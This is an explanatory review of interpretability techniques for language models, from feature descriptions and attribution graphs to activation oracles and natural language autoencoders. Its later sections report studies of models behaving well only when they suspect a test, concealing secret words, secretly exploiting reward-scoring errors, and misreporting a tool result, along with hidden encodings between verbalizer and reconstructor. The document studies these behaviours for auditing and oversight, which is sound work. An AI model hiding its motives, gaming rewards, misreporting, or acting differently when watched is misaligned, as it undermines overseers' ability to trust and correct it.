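- VocabProj uses direct projection. It multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding after the usual rescaling, then gives the language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
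- TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages of 32 tokens and averages the change in every token's score. The language model sees the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

In each case, GPT-4o mini wrote a description of the feature. A combination of methods could then produce a separate description. The features included SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama.

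The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and, separately, with each of two other features chosen at random. A language model judge read the three sets of texts and picked the one that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first.

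| Method | Gemma, SAE on residual stream | Gemma, SAE on MLP | Llama, SAE on residual stream | Llama Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, from the combined evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
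| All three, descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct did best of the three on inputs, and the other two usually did better on outputs. For neurons, MaxAct's descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time but identified the neuron's effects only slightly more often than guessing would. A more elaborate version of MaxAct, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity, raised the input score to 89.8% but the output score only to 39.0%. The exception was Llama's residual stream, where MaxAct did as well as TokenChange on outputs and better than VocabProj.

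Combining the methods helped most in Gemma, where using all the evidence beat the best single method on both tests. Joining the finished descriptions often gave a better output score but a worse input score, perhaps because a long description gives a judge more to recognise but makes it harder to write a sentence that fits. For Llama's neurons, however, VocabProj alone had the highest output score in the table. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. The methods are also limited by the vocabulary, since a feature that tracks position in a text, for example, may not promote any informative word.

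They also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the promoted words were more general than the exemplars, and for another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. One of these features, for instance, was active on text about business competition and promoted the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

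Because VocabProj and TokenChange don't need an activating input, they can also describe dead features, which made up as many as 29% of the features in some of Gemma's dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and used the tokens each one promoted and suppressed to write up to 1,600 prompts for it. Of these features, 62% of those from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from the MLPs, 576 in all, activated on at least one prompt. For 423 of them, the successful prompt was just the beginning-of-text marker and a single token. Some features had therefore looked dead only because the corpus lacked the right input. But one-token texts are so unusual that a response to one may be weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary writing.

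## Following the connections between codes inside the network

A code in the middle of a network can be hard to identify from the network's inputs and outputs alone. Its exemplars may be too varied to suggest a description, and it may affect the output only through later codes, so a list of the words it promotes reveals little. If an interpreter already knows the meanings of the codes that activate it and the codes it activates, only a few meanings may fit with both.

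### Reading the weights

Transcoders, the dictionaries that imitate an MLP, make connections easy to calculate. Each feature has a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream, and an encoder direction e, which determines what activates it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the direct contribution of a feature s to a later feature t at the same position in the text:

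contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The activity a_s changes from one input to the next. The dot product, which is the weight of the connection, is the same for every input, so an interpreter can calculate it without running any text through the network.

Suppose the toy network has a later feature for "toll", with the encoder (0.5, 1, 0, 0), and it becomes active when its input exceeds 3. The "bridge" code, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), has a weight of 1.06 to "toll". At its usual strength of 4.24, it contributes 4.5, which is enough to activate "toll". The "dog" code, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), has a weight of 0.35 and contributes only 1.5 at the same strength. The weights show a link from "dog" to "toll", although a dog alone never activates "toll". The link exists only because the codes for "dog" and "bridge" overlap.

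The same calculation can connect a feature to the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder by the embedding of every token to find which tokens would activate the feature most. They call the result a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

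Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features from their connections alone, without reading any text that activated them. They took a position where one feature was strongly active and traced the contributions to it backwards. They found features for semicolons at the same position, and features for an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973 at earlier positions. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and its exemplars included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". De-embeddings of the earliest features can nearly reveal the hidden text, so six of their studies excluded information about which of those features were active.

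In larger dictionaries, unused links like the one from "dog" to "toll" become a serious problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined a feature that promotes the names of games in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. Many of the feature's largest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked a larger sample of connections and found that, even among the strongest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text.

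One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = (d_s · e_t) × average(a_s·a_t) / average(a_t)

This made the top connections of the games feature much easier to interpret. However, it also promotes some tiny weights, and it misses inhibition because two features are never active together if one always switches the other off.

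Another remedy is to study only features that are active on a narrow task. For addition, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues had looked only at exemplars, they thought a 6 + 9 feature represented sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 usually came next.

### Making an attribution graph

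An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one input, and omits links which that input doesn't use. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer.

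The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so at each layer and position they add the missing part back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns. An attention head first calculates how much to draw from each earlier position, which is its pattern, and then copies information in those proportions. Holding the patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they had on this input makes everything between one feature's output and another's input linear. The contribution of s to t is then

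A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_p e_t · (π_p d_s)

The sum covers every route p from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. The matrix π_p describes how the route transforms the vector. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through a head multiplies it by the attention weight and by that head's own matrix. If s writes to several layers, the sum includes the contribution from each layer.

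Influence can also pass through another feature m. Writing w for the weight of each connection, the influence along that path is

a_s × w(s→m) × w(m→t)

as long as m is active. Longer paths simply have more weights to multiply. The following made-up numbers describe a model that has read "the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

| From | To | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
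| Dallas | Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Error term | Texas | – | – | 0.5 |
| Texas | Austin (output) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | Austin (output) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dallas | Austin (output) | 4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

"Texas" has an activity of 2.5, the sum of its inputs, and "Austin" has a score of 4. The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 to that score, and the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributes 1. According to the graph, removing "Texas" would halve the score.

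Real graphs can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They ignore the signs of the contributions and convert them to shares, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct links, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 25% of the input to "Austin" directly and 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 50%. Its total influence is 25% + 50% × 80% = 65%. Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important links between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links.

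A person then groups features that play the same role. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. No automatic method they tried could make all the groupings they needed.

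Because the finished graph describes the substitute network, the last step is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such a graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered "Austin" to the prompt about Dallas. The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

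The graph contained a group of features between "Dallas" and "say Austin". The input from "Dallas" would fit several descriptions, including "Dallas" itself and "large American cities". The connection to "say Austin" would fit "Austin" or "state capitals". "Texas" fits both connections, as well as the texts that activate these features. One of the features is active on passages about law and government in Texas. Law had little to do with this question, so those passages alone would have suggested too narrow a role for the feature here.

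When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a corresponding group of features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this. The two groups probably represent the states rather than "Austin" and "Sacramento", because the model stopped naming capitals when the researchers inhibited "say a capital". Substitutes that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the steps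 that follow.

The graph also had direct positive links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run freely after it. Up to that layer, a direct effect such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas" is guaranteed to match the graph. The model's answers are better evidence because they depend on later steps that the researchers didn't control. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push features well below zero, which suggests that each group of features captures only part of the mechanism.

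Arora and colleagues found similar steps in a different model without using a transcoder. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this kind and traced influence between its own neurons. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest answers. The researchers chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group, which had two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer.

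The neurons' existing descriptions, written from exemplars, were sometimes only loosely related to these roles. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group was described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues chose neurons with meaningful descriptions and already knew which steps Lindsey and colleagues had found, so the match between the groups and those steps is less persuasive than the effects of steering. For most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

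### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Transcoder errors are part of the problem. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features but still left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, while the one for the 18-layer model left an error of 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLPs without error terms, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because it excluded tokens that the original model had predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

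Error terms have no inputs, so every path that reaches one stops there. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model knew that 1945 was correct. *Tracing Attention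 Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. OpenAI researchers have since objected that this rarely produces simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

Graphs also normally show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. The researchers had to compare questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

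Even where a graph looks complete, the original model may work differently. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful but imperfect guide. When they made the same change in the original and substitute networks, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but diverged over later layers. The short paths of a cross-layer transcoder may add to this mismatch. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen prompt showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version can't show that exchange even if it happens in the model.

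Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a task that earlier researchers had already largely explained. GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The graph led to a feature that looked right from its exemplars, which showed it active just before the larger years in a series. But its direct effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. It favoured 62 even when the starting year was 1790, whereas the years favoured by the neurons that the earlier researchers had identified changed with the starting year. Goodfire suggests that the feature may behave differently in combination with others, which would make its role hard to read from its own connections.

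### Networks trained to have few connections

The links in an ordinary network are hard to follow because almost every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models that have few connections from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

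The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every other unit was held at its average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

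One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that is active on both kinds of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore shows why attention goes to a particular place, which attribution graphs leave out. Its main components have 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to work out what they do without knowing the task.

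A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to call for two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. They could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Few descriptions of codes in ordinary models have predicted such specific mistakes. However, this circuit is less isolated because it has hundreds of connections to the rest of the network.

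Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

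They have also tried to interpret an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activity into the other's. In a test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's code for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit to a code for whether a line of Python should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

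## Training a model to put a code into words

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation vector and describes it in ordinary sentences. With exemplars, promoted words or attribution graphs, someone still has to work out what the evidence has in common. Language models can describe vectors to some extent without training, because their later layers already turn the vectors from earlier layers into words. If an experimenter inserts a vector into a run whose prompt asks for a description, those layers may put its content into a sentence.

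### Patching and questioning

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in a general form. A model M reads a text S, and the experimenter copies M's activation vector at position i and layer l. A second model M*, which may be the same model, reads a prompt T, and the experimenter replaces M*'s vector at position i* and layer l* with the copy. M* then continues the prompt. If S is about Paris and T is "The name of the city is", the continuation should be "Paris". The logit lens is a special case in which the copied vector goes straight to the end of the network.

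Patching needs no training when the two models are the same, but its results depend on the prompt and the layers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers generally try every layer of the second model and count a success if any continuation contains the answer. A 32-layer model therefore gets 32 attempts.

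Training the second model, the verbalizer, on questions with known answers makes it more reliable. Suppose a chatbot has a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate. Researchers can take activation vectors from its conversations and train the verbalizer to answer questions about the chatbot's tone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) combined questions like these with yes-or-no questions about texts and a third task, predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the vectors. The third task supplied about 600,000 of the million training examples, and its answers can come from any text. They call the resulting models activation oracles.

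An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector. After the second layer, the vector v changes the activity h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + |h|·v/|v|

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the same oracle can read an activation vector, a dictionary feature or the difference between two vectors. Rescaling also discards the code's strength, so in the toy network (3, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) would have the same effect, although the bridge code is three times as strong in the first.

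Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had seen no vectors from such models during training and the prompts did not mention the word. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only questioned the model. However, the oracles often guessed wrongly, and they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

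### Natural language autoencoders

Questions with known answers can cover only what researchers already know how to check. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, needs no known answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but represents the activation vector as a paragraph of English instead of a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built from two modified copies of the model under study.

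The first copy is the verbalizer. It receives an activation vector h in place of one token's embedding, inside a fixed prompt that asks for four or five short descriptions of the vector's content. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without seeing h, and a trained linear map and offset turn its last vector into an estimate ĥ. Training tries to minimise

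loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

after scaling every activation vector to a length of 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If every estimate lay halfway between the average and the true vector, the remaining distance would be half as long and its square a quarter as large, so the FVE would be 0.75.

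Two untrained copies can't begin this way, because the verbalizer has never received a vector from the middle of the network as an embedding and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding vectors, so it starts by imitating one model's guesses about another. The reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. This stage brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

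The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and the reward for each is −|h − ĥ|². If "a bridge" leads to an error of 0.1 and "an animal" to an error of 0.6, training makes "a bridge" more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions. In the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the FVE rose to 0.6–0.8.

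The loss does not require the verbalizer to write readable English, or even to use words in a way that has any connection to their usual meanings. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original style. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

To find out whether the descriptions had become more informative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers. In one, a black square marked an answer to each of a series of multiple-choice questions, either always the correct one or always a wrong one, and a grader had to tell from the descriptions which it was. Scores on all five tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests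 can track an NLA's progress but can't show that it reveals anything the text doesn't.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could use a hidden encoding, communicating through word choice or order instead of meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did find private codes in a much simpler setting. The texts came from templates, so the true content of every vector was known. In a private code, a verbalizer might write "apples" whenever the text mentioned pears, because its partner had learned to turn "apples" into the vector for pears. Codes of this general kind appeared in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the false wording but still used the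 true claims, and this difference exposes the code. Paraphrasing might not expose it, because a faithful paraphrase of "apples" would still be about apples.

### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

The reconstructor turns text into vectors, so an experimenter can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

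They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor produced a vector from each version, and the difference between them gave a direction for steering:

Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α·|h|·Δ/|Δ|

Any reconstruction errors common to both versions cancel in Δ. When the experimenters added this direction at the line break with a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the whole vector with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement did change it in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

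The steering shows that the direction influences the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might have promoted that word without changing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, even though the edit introduced no number.

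They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influences the choice but point out that it could equally represent the instructions. The model might respond to the steering as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. The original behaviour was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

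### False details and truer themes

The description of the couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the prompt. Such inventions, called confabulations, are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

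The descriptions' claims about a text's theme were true more often than their claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that repeat across descriptions and confirm anything important by another method. They did this when they used NLAs to investigate why Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in other languages and misreported a tool's result.

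The training objective helps explain why false details persist. Suppose the text mentions Wales, but the reconstructor produces the same vector from "a bridge in Wales" and "a bridge in San Francisco". Both descriptions then earn the same reward, although the second is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

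Dingeto measured this more directly in a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by replacing specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed most instances of a topic known to be in the vectors. But the reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mainly on the general subject.

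Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help if it is done late in training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When the judge was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. When it was used only for the last 50 steps, after 500 without it, the claims became considerably more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the experimenters had injected.

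All these checks concern claims about the text, such as an invented quotation, which a reader can compare with the original. A claim that the model is suspicious can't be checked this way, because there is no transcript of the model's reasoning.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's researchers have used NLAs to look for a model's suspicion that its situation is artificial, because this suspicion may make the model behave better than it otherwise would, as it seemed to in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail test. When Opus 4.6 took a similar test, it declined to blackmail anyone. In one transcript, its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was artificial, but the NLA's descriptions included the idea that it was a constructed scenario.

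Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then took 50 random tokens from each of many responses and counted a response as showing test awareness if the description of any one token clearly referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

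Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness of being tested or left it unchanged. On all six evaluations where they tried steering Opus 4.6, measured awareness rose when they steered towards a direction associated with being tested and fell when they steered away from it.

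Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA may be detecting the artificiality of a prompt or the format of a benchmark, both of which would change in the same way when someone makes a prompt more realistic. The steering result is harder to explain this way, because the direction came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. Even so, a code for the topic of testing could appear in the descriptions without the model believing it was being tested.

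The percentages also don't give the probability that a model believes it is being tested. If each token's description were independent, mentions of testing in 0.6% of descriptions would mark 26% of responses as aware. On the blackmail test, the measured rate of awareness was lower than the rate at which the model expressed it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens described often missed the short passage where it did so. The rates are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often a model suspects a test.

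### Reading or guessing

Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it might produce a convincing description without reading much from the code. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) state in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in any test of whether a model can report its internal states, the answer must not be available from the input alone. They found that published tests of self-reports by models not trained to give them failed this condition, since simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models.

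A verbalizer's description can be true and still reveal nothing about what the model under study had worked out. Activation vectors contain much of the text that produced them, so the verbalizer may recover the words and then reason about them itself, which researchers call text inversion. It may also answer from facts stored in its own weights.

Li and colleagues tested both possibilities. They first used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the ordinary model when given the text instead of the activations. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the six types of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the verbalizer's.

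Li and colleagues next invented people and trained a target model on their biographies, which the verbalizer had not been trained on. When a person's attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by their name, the verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. With invented names and attributes, it got every answer wrong. They also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer trained on facts about the people and a target model that was not. The verbalizer still answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the target's activations could not have contained the answers.

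These facts may have been hard for any method to find. In a related experiment, a simple probe trained directly on the activations recovered only 18 to 38% of them. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their more broadly trained oracles. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained only a name, so text inversion can't explain the improvement.

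Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, held the nearby text constant instead. They gave Qwen3 32B puzzles in two versions, one complete and one missing essential information. The model's reasoning sometimes contained the same neutral words in both, such as "That means we only need to". An oracle that could read the model's state from the activations on those words should have told the two versions apart, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. When asked for the answers to arithmetic problems before the model had written them, the oracle kept giving 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

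They also asked an oracle about political topics that Qwen had been trained to avoid. Its answers included censored facts, but sometimes included more of them when it received no activations at all. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its later training had apparently weakened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), a conference version of the study, recommends also running every evaluation without activations as a standard check.

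One result did favour reading the activations. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the steering from the activations, but a language model that read the text did not.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply that some of the poor results come from the scoring. The oracles tend to answer "no" to every question, which gives 50% accuracy when half the correct answers are "yes". The probability they assign to "yes" may still be higher when "yes" is correct. On one test of whether a model had given in to the user's opinion, an oracle had 50% accuracy but ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time. The scoring can't account for all the failures, since Jakkli and colleagues had also used a ranking measure for a similar task and found only 60%.

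Bauer and colleagues also changed the training by having another model split passages of the target's reasoning in two and write questions about the second half. These questions would be hard to answer from the words of the first half but might be answerable from the target's activations on it. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They also reduced false answers by asking the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed. On the Taboo task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When at least eight of the ten answers agreed, which happened for 19% of items, the shared answer was right 94% of the time.

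Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) face the same doubt, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in not asking them a question. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian can build a plausible answer around the word "Russian", while an NLA has to mention it unprompted. An NLA also can't reproduce the full text of a passage that is longer than its description, although its descriptions do sometimes quote the text.

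Models that have learned to conceal a word give better evidence. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without further training, to twelve such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions, though some of these could be guesses if the model's own hints made the word obvious. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version, and the description of the difference revealed the word for most models. The subtraction cancels much of what the two runs have in common, which leaves less for text inversion to recover.

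An auditing experiment is harder to interpret. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about errors in the systems that score AI answers, then taught it to exploit those errors secretly. An AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its explanation might have come from the same training documents rather than from the activations. The activations seem to have made some difference, because an NLA for a later layer, where earlier work had found no code for the motive, mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

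In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions contain information that a model can't report from the text. They gave Qwen3 8B either documents or NLA descriptions of its own activations on them, and asked about a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost every wording of the questions. Text inversion alone would not explain this, since the model did worse with the full text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen had failed to report but that a stronger model could find in the text.

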